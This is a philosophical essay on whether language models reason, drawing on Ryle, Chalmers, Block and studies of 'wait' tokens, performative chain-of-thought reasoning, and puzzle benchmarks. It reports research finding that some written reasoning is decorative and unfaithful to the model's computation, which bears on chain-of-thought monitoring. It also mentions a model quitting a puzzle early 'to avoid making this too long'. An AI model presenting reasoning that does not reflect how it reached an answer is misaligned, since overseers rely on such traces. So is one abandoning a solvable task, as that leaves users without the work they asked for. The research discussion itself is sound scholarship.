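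Saying that the words are hidden doesn't help, because being hidden doesn't make a process thinking. The activations that add 36 and 59 are hidden from the user, but so are the ones that track the length of a line of text. Both are also physical, so that doesn't distinguish them either. Ryle objected to the official doctrine partly because it explained ordinary words like "calculates" by events that the people using those words couldn't inspect. People could tell that language models did sums long before anyone drew a diagram of how they did them. The diagram didn't show the model carrying the 1, but the model would have been adding whichever method it used.

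The researchers also had to know what adding is before they started. To find out what a feature did, they checked when it was active over ten thousand sums. They called one feature a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 because it was active when there was a 6 and a 9 to add. Without the sums, they would have seen a number going up and down and not known what it did.

But this argument can't show that the inside of a model never matters to how we should describe it. Suppose a model had memorised the answer to each of the ten thousand sums. It would get 95 for 36 and 59, but we would probably say that it had remembered the answer, not calculated it. A follower of Ryle could reply that we could tell the difference by asking the model to add three-digit numbers, and often we could. But the researchers settled the question about Dallas by looking inside the model, and it is hard to see how anyone could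 have discovered from the answer "Austin" that the model was using both a shortcut and two steps.

Ryle could accept more of this than one might expect. On his account, driving carefully is partly a matter of what the driver is ready to do. Replacing "rabbit" with "green" at the line break likewise shows what the model would write if things were slightly different, and the lens measures a kind of readiness to write a certain word. But he would reject the idea that this readiness is another performance behind the printed line, and that it alone deserves to be called thinking.

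### A log of thoughts

The philosopher David Chalmers is more hopeful about finding thoughts inside a network. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes a "thought logging" system. It would take in facts about what an AI system is computing, and perhaps about its surroundings, and produce a running list of the AI's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that it is raining or hoping that it will stop. Ideally it would also record the AI's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible for it. Chalmers accepts that such a system would be very hard to build. He says that even our methods for working out people's attitudes are piecemeal and rely mostly on behaviour.

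Someone who wants such a log can say that a state inside a network is a belief because of what it does, such as leading to certain answers and further beliefs, just as Fodor said that a sentence is in someone's "belief box" because of its role. She needn't believe that a process becomes thinking by being hidden. On this view, the experiments with the spider and the rabbit are early successes. The researchers found a state, worked out its role, and changed what the model did by changing the state. It would be odd to deny that the state helped produce the model's answer.

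A follower of Ryle can accept all of that and still object that the log leaves something out, or at least that no existing tool could produce it. Gurnee and colleagues concede that their lens treats the workspace as a loose collection of words. If the lens returns "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell whether the model represents spiders as having eight legs, or whether it accepts that claim, doubts it or is only considering it. Ryle complained that lists of words leave out exactly this. But this is a limitation of the tool, and a better tool might overcome it.

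The swapped Spanish passage is a harder case for the log. After the swap, the model identifies the passage as French and gives "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but it continues writing in Spanish and still detects an inserted French sentence. For Ryle, believing that a passage is in Spanish means being ready to do many things, and the altered model is ready to do only some of them. He could argue that once we have said which, there is nothing more to find out about what it *really* believes.

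Chalmers has a possible reply, because he would let the log include attitudes other than the familiar ones. It could record one state that guides what the model says about the passage and another that guides how it continues the passage, without calling both of them beliefs. That record would be accurate, but whoever wrote it would be sorting the states by what the model does with them.

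## When a model writes "wait, let me check", is it checking?

A reasoning model often interrupts a calculation to write something like "Wait, let me check that." If a person muttered this, we would normally assume she was checking, though an actor could say it without checking anything. If Ryle's composer is humming "experimentally", a wrong note should stop him. Similarly, we can ask whether a model's words of doubt affect what it does next.

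If a model is really checking, we should see three signs of it:

- It catches mistakes, so it expresses doubt more often after a mistake than after a correct step.
- The result of the check affects the answer. If the check turns up a mistake, the model changes its answer to fit.
- Its answers get worse when we remove the checks.

A single check needn't show all of these signs. An accountant who adds up a column twice and gets the same total has changed nothing, but she was still checking, because she would have corrected the total if it had been wrong. So to tell whether a model is checking, we have to look at many cases, or change something and see what happens.

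### Where "wait" comes from

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero. An updated survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), explains that DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked solutions to imitate. Simple rules rewarded it for right answers in the right format. During training, the model began to go back over its own working, which the developers called an "aha moment". According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark these reconsiderations.

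This seemed to show that rewards for right answers could teach a model to check its work. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics questions to the base model, which is the model as it was before DeepSeek began rewarding it. It already wrote "Aha!" and "wait". In the middle of a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." (The formula it gave next was correct.)

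R1-Zero reconsidered more often than the base model did, so Liu and colleagues looked at whether this helped. They took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reconsidered, collected a hundred responses to each, and compared the responses with reconsideration to those without. For nearly half of the questions, the responses with reconsideration were no more accurate. They say reconsidering may still have helped during training by leading the model to explore more ways of solving a problem.

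Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many models. In 18 of the cases they examined, developers had taken a model that hardly ever wrote "wait" and trained it by rewarding right answers. Accuracy typically rose by about 43 percentage points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18. One of these models went from 11 to 91 per cent on a set of mathematics problems and wrote "wait" four times in more than two million tokens. Most models that do use the word seem to have learned it from training text that included worked reasoning.

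A model can also correct itself without saying "wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions an attempt to repeat DeepSeek's training that produced complex self-correction without any such exclamations. And a phrase that sounds like checking may describe something else. Liu and colleagues give the example of a response that proposed to "increase *k* and check again", when it was just trying one number after another. So we can't measure how much a model checks by counting such phrases.

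Habits of checking may matter more than the words. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues gave models a little training in habits such as verifying results and backtracking from dead ends. Training with rewards then improved these models a lot, even when they had lacked the habits before. The researchers call the habits a causal factor in the improvement. Their main task was Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. The habits suit this puzzle because a player has to try a combination, see whether it hits the target and go back if it doesn't.

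Kou and colleagues trained a small model on 512 correct solutions to which they had added sentences beginning with "Wait", then rewarded it for right answers. Its accuracy rose from 41 to 78 per cent, and it stopped writing "wait". This doesn't contradict Gandhi's result, because a model can learn to write "wait" without learning to check its work.

### Planted mistakes

To see whether "wait" has anything to do with mistakes, Kou and colleagues gave a model the beginning of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic mistake planted in it. They let the model continue both, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within two sentences. They tested a model called OLMo-3 before and after its developers had rewarded it for right answers:

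| | "Wait" after a mistake | "Wait" after correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewards | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After the rewards | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The rewards made the model write "wait" more often in both cases, so we need to know whether it also got better at telling them apart. The researchers used a standard measure from the study of perception:

*d*′ = *z*(rate after a mistake) − *z*(rate after correct steps)

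Here *z* turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes zero. If the model wrote "wait" equally often in both cases, *d*′ would be zero. It was 0.77 before the rewards and 1.29 after, so the model got better at telling mistakes from correct steps.

This is good evidence that OLMo-3 catches mistakes more often than chance, but it doesn't mean that a typical "wait" follows a mistake. Suppose that one step in twenty is wrong. In a thousand steps, the model would write "wait" after about 37 of the 50 mistakes and about 241 of the 950 correct steps, so only about one "wait" in eight would follow a mistake. The experiment also used only arithmetic mistakes and didn't record whether the model went on to fix them.

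A model's activations may contain better information about its mistakes than its words do. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), researchers trained probes, small programs that read one piece of information from the activations. The probes could tell whether an answer the model reached partway through its reasoning was right. Yet the models still rechecked correct answers, so a probe can find information that the model makes little use of.

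### Checks that change nothing

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and examined the reasoning that continued after a model had reached an answer. More than 90 per cent of the time, this further reasoning left the answer unchanged. The share of cases in which it turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2 per cent. It took up 17 to 48 per cent of the text, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

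We should expect few corrections from a model that is usually right the first time, so the checks may be more useful than these figures suggest. If a model gets 80 answers out of 100 right at first and 83 in the end, it has fixed at least three of its 20 mistakes. It would be checking poorly rather than pretending to check. Kang and colleagues also didn't count mistakes that the models caught before giving a first answer. But the models reconsidered more on easier problems, where they had fewer mistakes to find, and that is more suspicious than the low number of corrections.

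In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) investigated when a model settles on its answer. They trained probes to predict the model's final answer from its activations, and had another model guess the answer from the written reasoning alone. On easy multiple-choice questions, the probes could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the other model could. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, a probe predicted its answer with more than 90 per cent confidence from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On harder science questions, the probes and the other model improved together as the reasoning went on, which suggests that the written reasoning was helping to produce the answer.

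The researchers call the first kind of reasoning "performative". That may be too harsh, because we can often predict what somebody will conclude from a real check. The accountant may be 90 per cent sure of her total before she adds up the column again. To show that the model wasn't really checking, we would have to give it a reason to change its answer and find that it didn't.

Boppana and colleagues write in their summary that sudden realisations and backtracking occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. Their figures show a smaller difference. On the easy questions, such moments made up 2.0 per cent of steps when the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5 per cent otherwise. The timing also followed no consistent pattern. Sometimes the model reconsidered soon after a shift in the probe's prediction, sometimes it reconsidered before one, and sometimes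 neither made the other more likely. So a "wait" is some evidence that the model hasn't settled on an answer, but not that it is changing its mind at that moment.

Some changes of strategy might also be for the worse. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for places where a model switched from one strategy to another. In a small model, only about 3 per cent of responses to mathematics problems contained such a switch, and 14 per cent of those were right, compared with 33 per cent of the others. Hard problems probably explain part of the gap, but even among attempts at the same problem, those that switched strategy were less likely to succeed.

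This doesn't show that the changes of strategy did harm, because a model may change its strategy when an attempt is already going badly. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted the model to answer again with the words "Wait, we need to reconsider", accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 32 to 41 per cent. About 50,600 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right ones became wrong. So reconsidering can help even a model that rarely does it well without prompting. But we can't credit those words with the improvement without knowing how well the model does when it simply tries again.

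All these studies used a language model to label at least some of the text, which is risky. Kou and colleagues had experts read 60 sentences written by OLMo-3 before and after the rewards. The experts' labels showed revisions rising from 1 to 16 per cent, whereas the labels from one of the judge models showed them falling from 26 to 13 per cent. But d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared their judge model's labels with people's and found good agreement.

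### Taking a step away

Removing or altering a check is the most direct way to find out whether it does anything. Kang and colleagues stopped models early, after the models had produced a few plausible answers. This shortened the text by about a quarter and lowered accuracy by less than 3 per cent. The rest of the text would therefore have improved accuracy, though not by much for its length.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested reasoning one step at a time. They slightly altered the numbers in a step and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score is the average of the two changes, ignoring whether they are up or down:

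score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

The test is done twice because a good check may add nothing when the earlier working is right. Suppose altering a check lowers the model's confidence only from 90 to 88 per cent when the earlier steps are intact, but from 60 to 10 per cent when they contain mistakes. The score is then ½ (0.02 + 0.50), or 0.26. The model didn't need the check this time, but would have relied on it if its earlier working had been wrong.

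Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores close to zero. On a set of mathematics problems, about 35 per cent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large model from 2026, scored 0.005 or less. For the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, it was nearly 60 per cent. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model gave a wrong answer without using the check. They could also adjust a model's activations so that it used a check that otherwise had no effect, and corrected its mistake.

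This method works better for sums than for sentences such as "Wait, let's try another approach", which may have no numbers to alter. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead had a model continue its reasoning a hundred times from just before a sentence and a hundred times from just after it, then compared the final answers. They excluded continuations in which the model wrote much the same sentence again. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt affected the answer more than calculations did.

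When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and demanded an answer, calculations seemed to matter most. Both results can be right, because once a model has decided to list every case, the calculations that follow may be more or less inevitable, even though it can't answer without them. But the study used mainly one model, with ten hard problems and two responses to each.

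In a very simple case, researchers have found part of the mechanism for checking. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model only to solve Countdown puzzles. They could stop it from verifying its answers by disabling as few as three attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They found similar components in a general reasoning model.

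We can't reliably identify the important steps just by reading. Kevin Du and colleagues found in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) that the text gives a fair indication of which steps mattered when the answer is wrong, but hardly any when it is right.

### Two checks on a carpenter's sum

An invented example shows how these tests could tell a real check from an ornament. Suppose that we ask a model what a carpenter will pay for a 17-inch shelf and an 18-inch shelf if wood costs 10 cents an inch, and it writes:

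1. The shelves are 17 and 18 inches long.
2. 17 + 18 = 25, so he needs 25 inches of wood.
3. Wait, 7 + 8 is 15, so I have to carry the 1. He needs 35 inches.
4. At 10 cents an inch, 35 inches cost $3.50.
5. Wait, let me check that. 35 × 10 cents is $3.50, which is right.

The model then answers "$3.50". Both lines that begin with "wait" are correct, and both sound equally careful. These (also invented) results would show that only the line about carrying was a real check:

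| What we do | The line about carrying | The line about the price |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the line and let the model continue many times | It usually answers $2.50 | It still answers $3.50 |
| Change the line before it, then let the model write its own next line | When we correct 25 to 35, it rarely writes "wait" | When we change $3.50 to $3.80, it writes "wait" as usual and says that $3.80 is right |
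| See whether the model follows the line | When we change 35 to 37, it answers $3.70 | When we change line 4 to $3.80 but keep the check, it answers $3.80 |

We learn very little from deleting the line about the price, because the price was already right and even a real check would have had nothing to correct. A more useful test is to put a wrong price in line 4. If the model catches the error, we should call the original line 5 a real check that found nothing wrong.

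Deleting the line about carrying could mislead us in a different way. The model might notice its mistake again and correct it in other words, and the answer would stay at $3.50. That would show that the model didn't need this particular line, but it would be a sign of good checking rather than evidence that the line was ornamental.

*Drop the Act* (2026) describes a real response with a similar pattern. The model first answered 1,200 to a school problem about a dragon, then subtracted the dragon's reach, corrected its answer to 200, and later restated it. The researchers wanted to train models to leave out idle text, so they counted the restatement, but not the correction, as performative. They drew the line at the point where the model, if interrupted, could first give the right answer. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the written reasoning caused the model to reach that answer.

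### Is checking enough for trying to find out?

A spelling checker shows all three signs. It marks misspelled words far more often than correct ones, its suggestions change our final text, and that text is worse when we turn it off. We say it checks our spelling, but few people would say it is trying to find out whether we spelled "necessary" correctly. Trying to find out is the sort of thing Ryle meant by "experimentally".

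A spelling checker has only one way of checking, but a person without a dictionary can ask a friend how to spell a word, or write it both ways to see which looks right. We could test whether a model is this flexible by stopping it from adding the shelves again in the same way. It might then subtract 17 from its total to see if it gets 18, or work from a rough estimate. A model that found a new way to check whenever we blocked the old one would be much more like a person trying to find something out. The experiments with planted mistakes don't test for this.

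But a model that passed this test might still seem to lack something, because its developers rewarded it for right answers and it had no aim of its own in checking. Boppana and colleagues write that a reasoning model's "intent" in communicating is at most a means to the results that its training rewards, and they use this to explain why its text can be long and unhelpful to a reader. That seems plausible, but trying to find something out doesn't require communicating well, just as a detective's notes may be useless to everyone else.

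It also can't matter much that the aim came from somebody else. The accountant checks the column because her employer pays her to, and she learned to care about accuracy from her teachers. A schoolboy may check his sums only because he'll miss his lunch if they are wrong. Both are still trying to find out whether their answers are right.

Those who require aims of one's own may mean that something has to matter to whoever is checking. The accountant may be proud of her work, for example, and the schoolboy wants his lunch. If trying requires that something matter, a model could pass every test described here without trying to find anything out, because the tests measure only what its checks respond to and what they change. Ryle's account doesn't settle whether trying requires this, since he took for granted that the man on the rock wanted an answer.

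## Do language models reason, or only produce text that looks like reasoning?

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a 2022 survey that asked researchers in language technology whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed. More experiments with planted mistakes might not settle the disagreement, because people can agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether to call it reasoning.

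### Parrots

The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, meaning that they string words together according to probabilities. They argued that because a model's training never includes sharing a thought with a listener, nothing in its text comes from an intention to communicate or from a picture of the world, and readers supply whatever sense they find there. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that hasn't drawn Winston Churchill, even though its track in the sand happens to look like him.

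This suspicion has sometimes been correct. BERT, an early language model, did nearly as well as people on a test in which it read a short argument and chose which of two statements fitted it. As Mitchell and Krakauer recount, another group of researchers then noticed that words such as "not" often indicated the right answer. When they changed the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

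A common version of the argument is that a model can't be reasoning because it only predicts the next word. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call this the redescription fallacy, because it treats what a system learned to do in training as a full description of what it does now. To predict what comes after "17 + 18 =", a network needs some way of getting to 35, and one way is to add. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that we can also explain people's behaviour in terms of brain cells, but we don't usually conclude that people have no reasons for what they do. They add that "it predicts the next word" fits any text a model could write, so it doesn't help us predict which problems the model will get right.

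Bender's own argument is better than this one because it appeals to a model's history, which she claims is the wrong kind. A perfect copy of a penny isn't a penny if a forger made it, and perhaps a sentence doesn't mean anything if the process that produced it never involved talking to anyone. But developers now also train models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Millière and Buckner describe an argument that this training gives some of a model's internal states the function of tracking facts, since people prefer accurate answers.

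Researchers can investigate whether a model has any picture of the world. In one study, they trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board, and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they altered the activations to flip a piece, the model's next move was legal for the altered board. Later work suggested that the model relied on a large collection of local rules, some of which conflicted, rather than on a single consistent map, but it still used more than word order.

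Bender's argument seems stronger as a claim about communication than as a claim about reasoning, because the carpenter who mutters his sum is reasoning but isn't trying to tell anybody anything.

### Learning from language

In "Large Language Mistake", a 2025 article in The Verge, Benjamin Riley argued that a machine built from language doesn't think, because language isn't thought. He cited evidence from brain research that people who lose their language can often still reason. He wrote that language models only imitate the way we use language to communicate, and contrasted this with the "separate and distinct cognitive process" of thinking.

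The first step is well supported, at least for many kinds of reasoning, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Training a network on language doesn't limit it to doing what the brain's language areas do. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned from text, and researchers found a feature in it for adding a 6 and a 9, which the model also used to work out the year of a journal. rollofthedice2's blog post *The Larger Language Mistake* makes a related point. The neuroscientists Riley relies on say that language "reflects" human thinking, and a reflection has to share some structure with what it reflects. Even if the brain handles language and reasoning separately, text can carry a lot of information about how people reason. This shows only that a network could learn to reason from text.

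Riley also says that a person without language can still fall in love and find her way about, whereas a language model without language has nothing left. But if a firm of accountants dealt with its clients only by post, and the post stopped, no work would go in or out. It would be wrong to conclude that the accountants did nothing except write letters.

Rothschild draws almost the opposite lesson from the same models. He argues that language models can combine information from many domains in one inference. Domains are the areas into which psychologists divide what we reason about, such as number, location, and what other people want. For example, he asked a model what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. Knowing about tables, slopes and things that roll helps to answer this question. He accepts that the models he discusses are weaker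 at careful logic and at keeping track of long arguments.

He has a good reply to the charge of parroting. A model could copy its whole answer without solving any problem only if its training text contained the question and the answer together. If the text contained only the answer, the model would still have to work out that this passage answered the question, which may be as hard as writing a new answer.

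### Should we call them thoughts?

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) make the narrower objection that a reader cannot treat a model's chain of thought as showing how it reached its answer. They accept that models do better when they write a chain of thought first, and they do not object to research on why. They ask whether the prompt and the chain lead to the solution "in some logical way", and their evidence includes the transformers that solved mazes after training on other mazes' records.

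Valmeekam and colleagues think that the word "thinking" has misled researchers. After DeepSeek found that R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought, it gave the released model extra training to make them easier to read, although a readable chain needn't be more accurate. Other researchers have treated a longer chain as a sign of more effort. Valmeekam and colleagues also warn against relying on these chains to monitor models where safety is critical until better evidence connects them with what the network computes.

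Their discussion of the "aha moment" is less convincing. They write that a person who says "aha" may be announcing a sudden change in her internal state, but that a model has no such state, and its next pass differs from the last only because the text is one token longer. A model does start each pass from the text, but the activations it computes from that text are internal states too, and they can change a great deal from one word to the next. In the rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" became active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. An "aha" could follow a change like this, but experiments have so far given mixed results on whether it usually does.

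Kambhampati and colleagues have a strong case against assuming that a chain of thought is reasoning because it reads like reasoning, but a weaker case for never calling it reasoning. When researchers changed 24 to 20 in a model's working about televisions, the model went on to calculate 6 per cent, as a reader of the altered working would expect. We may have to decide case by case whether a chain of thought contributes to the answer, as we do with people who talk while they calculate.

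### Taking one thing to support another

If a man reads that it is raining in Cardiff and thinks of his aunt, who lives there, one thought has led to another, but he hasn't inferred anything. The philosopher Paul Boghossian proposed in 2014 that inferring a conclusion also requires "taking" the premises to support it. As Millière and Buckner explain, accounts of this kind treat reasoning as something a person does with her beliefs and intentions. If language models have no beliefs, then on these accounts they can't reason, however good their answers are.

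It is hard to say what it means to take premises to support a conclusion. In a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts two premises but won't accept the conclusion without a third, that if the first two are true then the conclusion is true. Achilles adds it, and the tortoise accepts it but then asks for a fourth premise connecting the first three to the conclusion. If taking premises to support a conclusion just means believing one more premise, nobody will ever reach the conclusion. This is much like Ryle's regress about the chef and his recipe.

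A follower of Ryle could say that taking premises to support a conclusion is being ready to give up the conclusion if the premises change. The carpenter takes the lengths of his shelves to support "thirty-five" if he would give up that answer on learning that one shelf is an inch longer. He doesn't also need to think that the lengths support it. On this reading, a model could meet the condition, and we could test for it by changing a premise. Boghossian might reply that a thermostat also changes its output when its input changes, whereas he wants the reasoner to appreciate that her premises are good reasons.

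Many philosophers reject the condition because it seems to rule out unconscious reasoning and most reasoning by animals. They look instead for a difference in how one state leads to the next. Millière and Buckner, following Nicholas Shea, distinguish steps that depend on their particular subject matter from steps that work the same way whatever they are about. A model trained on many uses of "curiosity killed the cat" may produce "cat" after "curiosity killed the" without being able to do anything similar with other words. The step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" is of the second kind, because it works whether P is about cats or interest rates.

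Researchers have found something like the second kind in a transformer trained on short computer programs. Suppose that in one program *a* equals *b*, *b* equals *c*, and *c* equals 7, and the transformer has to give the value of *a*. Early in training, it used shortcuts that worked only for some programs, but it later developed a method of following such chains whatever the letters and numbers were. One study of an ordinary language model found that it had a general method for judging syllogisms, but that its knowledge of the world could override it. For example, such a model might accept "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, even though it doesn't follow from the premises. People make this mistake too, and we don't conclude that they can't reason.

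Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang deny that models think for a different reason. As Millière and Buckner report the argument, a model can at best draw conclusions about bananas from premises about how often people use the word "bananas", which are poor evidence about fruit. Thinking has to be at least roughly rational, so the model isn't thinking about bananas. One weakness is the assumption that the statistics are the model's premises. They explain how the network came to have its settings, but the model need not reason from them, just as I don't reason from facts about my schooling when I do long division.

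Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply in *How LLMs Might Think* that even if models aren't rational, they might think in the way the man thought of his aunt. On this view, a model's mind would be purely associative, with one state leading to another but not for reasons, good or bad. This usefully reminds us that thinking includes more than reasoning. But the transformer that follows chains of letters seems to do more than associate, so "purely associative" may be too strong for some models.

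### Playing the part

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) accept that "parrot" was a fair description of earlier language models, but they think it no longer fits reasoning models, which imitate a person thinking out loud, try out the paths they have written down, and go on from there. Unlike a parrot, these models get information from what they write. They conclude that imitating reasoning can be a way of reasoning, but that it is brittle because the models lack common sense and experience of the world.

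Imitating an activity usually isn't a way of doing it, but imitating addition can be. An actor who plays a surgeon doesn't cure anyone. Suppose, though, that Ryle's actor plays the carpenter without a script, and people in the audience call out shelf lengths he has never heard before. If he gives the right total every night, he must be adding, or somebody must be telling him the answers.

This supports Kempt and Lavie, with one exception. The actor might do the sum by a quick method while he mutters the carpenter's slower one. He would still be adding, but not by the method the audience hears. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it explained that it had carried the 1, though it had added another way. So a model that imitates reasoning on new problems and gets them right is probably reasoning, but we can't assume that it reasons by the steps it writes.

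Some critics say models lack the theories of cause and effect that people use to rule out possibilities. Somebody who understands why a wheel turns can tell that a machine won't work even if she has never read about one like it. Kempt and Lavie think this gap helps explain the models' odd mistakes, but they doubt that it justifies dismissing everything else the models do.

### Answering a question

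Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are more willing to attribute mental states to models. Their argument, as Millière and Buckner summarise it, starts from the everyday remark that models answer our questions. We are good at recognising answers, and we can do it without looking inside anyone's head. But answering is something one does on purpose and in light of one's beliefs, so if a model really answers, it also has beliefs and intentions.

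But someone who doubts that a model has beliefs can agree that answering requires beliefs and conclude that the model doesn't really answer. We say that a cash machine refuses to give us money, though few of us think it has made a decision. Cappelen and Dever can reply that we soon run out of such things to say about a cash machine, whereas we can ask a model why it gave an answer, object to a step, and get a relevant reply. That is a real difference, and a sceptic should do more to address it than point out that both are machines.

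Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more cautious. They think that models have internal states that represent the world, but they doubt that these amount to beliefs, because rewording a question can change a model's answer. It is also difficult to identify beliefs from a model's internal states. In one experiment, probes trained to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that often goes with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence.

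Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. They begin with an argument from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. If we had written to a pen-pal for a lifetime, we would not need to see her to conclude that she had a mind, so it would be arbitrary to change our view if we learned she was a machine. They treat this conclusion as a starting point that evidence could overturn. They also think some mental states require less than others. If a belief is an internal state with a certain content and the right effects on a system's behavior, a model might have beliefs without feeling anything.

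The pen-pal argument is weaker for a machine that learned to write from millions of people's letters, because it would sound like somebody with a mind whether or not it had one. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this for a model's reports of its feelings, since its training text contains so many descriptions of feelings, but they don't think it applies in the same way to reasoning. They seem to be right, because copying the solution to a problem nobody has solved is much harder than copying a description of a headache without having one.

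### A machine that looks everything up

Another way to defend the models is to say that believing or reasoning consists in being disposed to do certain things. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has defended a similar view of belief, on which a believer is disposed to act, think and feel as we'd expect of someone with that belief. Ryle's account is an obvious ancestor of this view. On such a view we shouldn't expect a plain yes or no about every model, because a model may have some of the dispositions and lack others. If feelings count, a model might not fully qualify as a believer even if it said and did everything a believer would.

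In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that poses a problem for views of this kind, at least if they are based only on outward behaviour. A huge team of programmers writes down every conversation of up to an hour that a person could have, choosing a sensible reply at every point, and stores them all in the machine. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the next line. It can discuss Shakespeare, solve a riddle and correct itself when we object, but it does all this by looking up replies. Most people credit the programmers with the intelligence, rather than the machine.

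Nobody could build a machine that looks up every answer in a table. Even a table that covered only single questions of twenty tokens, with 50,000 tokens to choose from, would need about 10⁹⁴ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model can't be such a machine either, because it has far too little room to store an answer to everything people ask it. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that models produce text their training never contained. Models have memorised some passages, but they must produce the rest in some way that takes less storage.

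But Block's example is about what reasoning is, so it doesn't matter that the machine is impossible to build. If the machine would say everything a reasoner would say and still isn't reasoning, then reasoning must involve more than a disposition to say those things. We would still say that a person who died after an hour's conversation had been thinking, so it doesn't help a defender of dispositions much to point out that the machine would have nothing to say after an hour. It is better to admit that how the answers are produced also matters, as it would for a model that had memorised the answers to ten thousand sums.

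This is a problem for Ryle, who was suspicious of anyone who looked behind what people do for its causes. But it doesn't commit us to a ghost. Block's machine doesn't reason because it looks up each reply instead of working it out, and we can say this without supposing that working something out is an extra event that goes along with the words.

### Disks, pegs and boats

Many people conclude from language models' mistakes that the models do not reason. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a pupil who does well in her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance in anyone else's. The tutor would suspect that she had memorised his questions. Similarly, a model's strange failures may suggest that its successes were not due to reasoning.

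*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), is a well-known example of this kind of argument. The researchers gave models four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023. The researchers used a program to check every move.

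"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with similar models that didn't write a long chain of thought first. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on harder ones, and both failed completely on the hardest. Just below that level of difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write less, though they were well under their length limit. When the prompt included the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same point.

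Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. (He credits Claude Opus, a language model, with most of the writing.) An important objection concerns another of the puzzles, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, so failing to solve it was not a mistake. But this objection doesn't explain other failures, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

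Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers, but this can't explain most of the Tower of Hanoi failures. At his estimate of ten tokens a move, the 255 moves for eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write up to 64,000. He accepts that most of the failures came well before the limit, and suggests that the models chose to stop. When someone else repeated the experiment, one model wrote that it would stop there "to avoid making this too long".

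Small slips may explain part of the collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, its chance of getting *m* moves right in a row is *p* to the power *m*. Lawsen gives this formula for tokens, and we can apply it to moves:

| Disks | Moves | No slips, if 99% of moves are right | No slips, if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
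| 10 | 1,023 | Almost never | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost never | 2% |

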